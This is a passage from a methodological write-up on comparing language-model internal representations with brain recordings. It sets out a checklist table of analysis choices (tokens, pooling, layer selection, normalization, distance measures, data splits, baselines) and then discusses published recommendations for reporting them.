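|---|---|---|
| Exact input string | "The river was high. The bridge was closed." Earlier sentences of the same passage, then the item, joined by spaces. No string reaches the model's limit. | Evidence on context and truncation |
| Special tokens | One start token at position 0. No chat template or end marker. | Evidence on first-position vectors |
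| Target span | Positions 6 to 9, "The bridge was closed", without the final period | Evidence on periods and template tokens |
| Pooling | Mean over the target span. Repeated with position 9 alone. | Evidence that pooling can reverse a ranking |
| Layer and how chosen | Layer 14 of 24, with embeddings as layer 0. Highest cross-validated score on four topics reserved for this choice. Scores for all layers in a plot. | Evidence on selection inflation |
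| Normalization | Encoding: each dimension standardised with the training data's mean and standard deviation. RSA: each dimension standardised over the 192 scored sentences. | Evidence on dominant dimensions, and *ReSi*'s results on scaling |
| Distance measure | One minus correlation for both model and brain. Rank correlation between the two matrices. | Recommended in part by *ReSi* |
| Data split | 16 remaining topics in eight folds, with two whole topics held out each time | Recommended by AlKhamissi and colleagues |
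| Baselines | Sentence position and word count. Fixed word vectors. Twenty copies of the model with random weights. Random sentences as input. | Recommended in part by Parra, Jia, and Kauf and colleagues |

Published recommendations are most specific about the data split and baselines. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend holding out whole topics, which halved the raw scores of trained models on Pereira2018. For baselines, Parra recommends matched random weights, Jia recommends strong controls, and Kauf and colleagues recommend random sentences or word lists. Feghhi and colleagues argue that a score supports a claim about shared computation only if the brain activity the model predicts reflects core language processing, which is why the baselines should include position and word count.

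*ReSi* recommends choosing a distance measure to suit the task and calls for shared best practices. Naming the distance for both systems is useful because a study may use a different one for each. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, for example, uses cosine distance for the model and Euclidean distance for the brain, which a reader could not tell from the term "RSA" alone.

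The remaining entries and one refinement to the RSA analysis follow from the evidence on how each choice changes the vectors. The 192 scored sentences form 18,336 pairs, of which 288 come from the same passage. Sentences in those 288 pairs share preceding text in the model and are close in time in the scanner, so the analyst should leave the pairs out or report the result with and without them.

The record should include at least one complete input string with its token positions, because a verbal description can fit several versions of the code. The example would have to be one of the longest inputs to expose an error like Parra's truncation.
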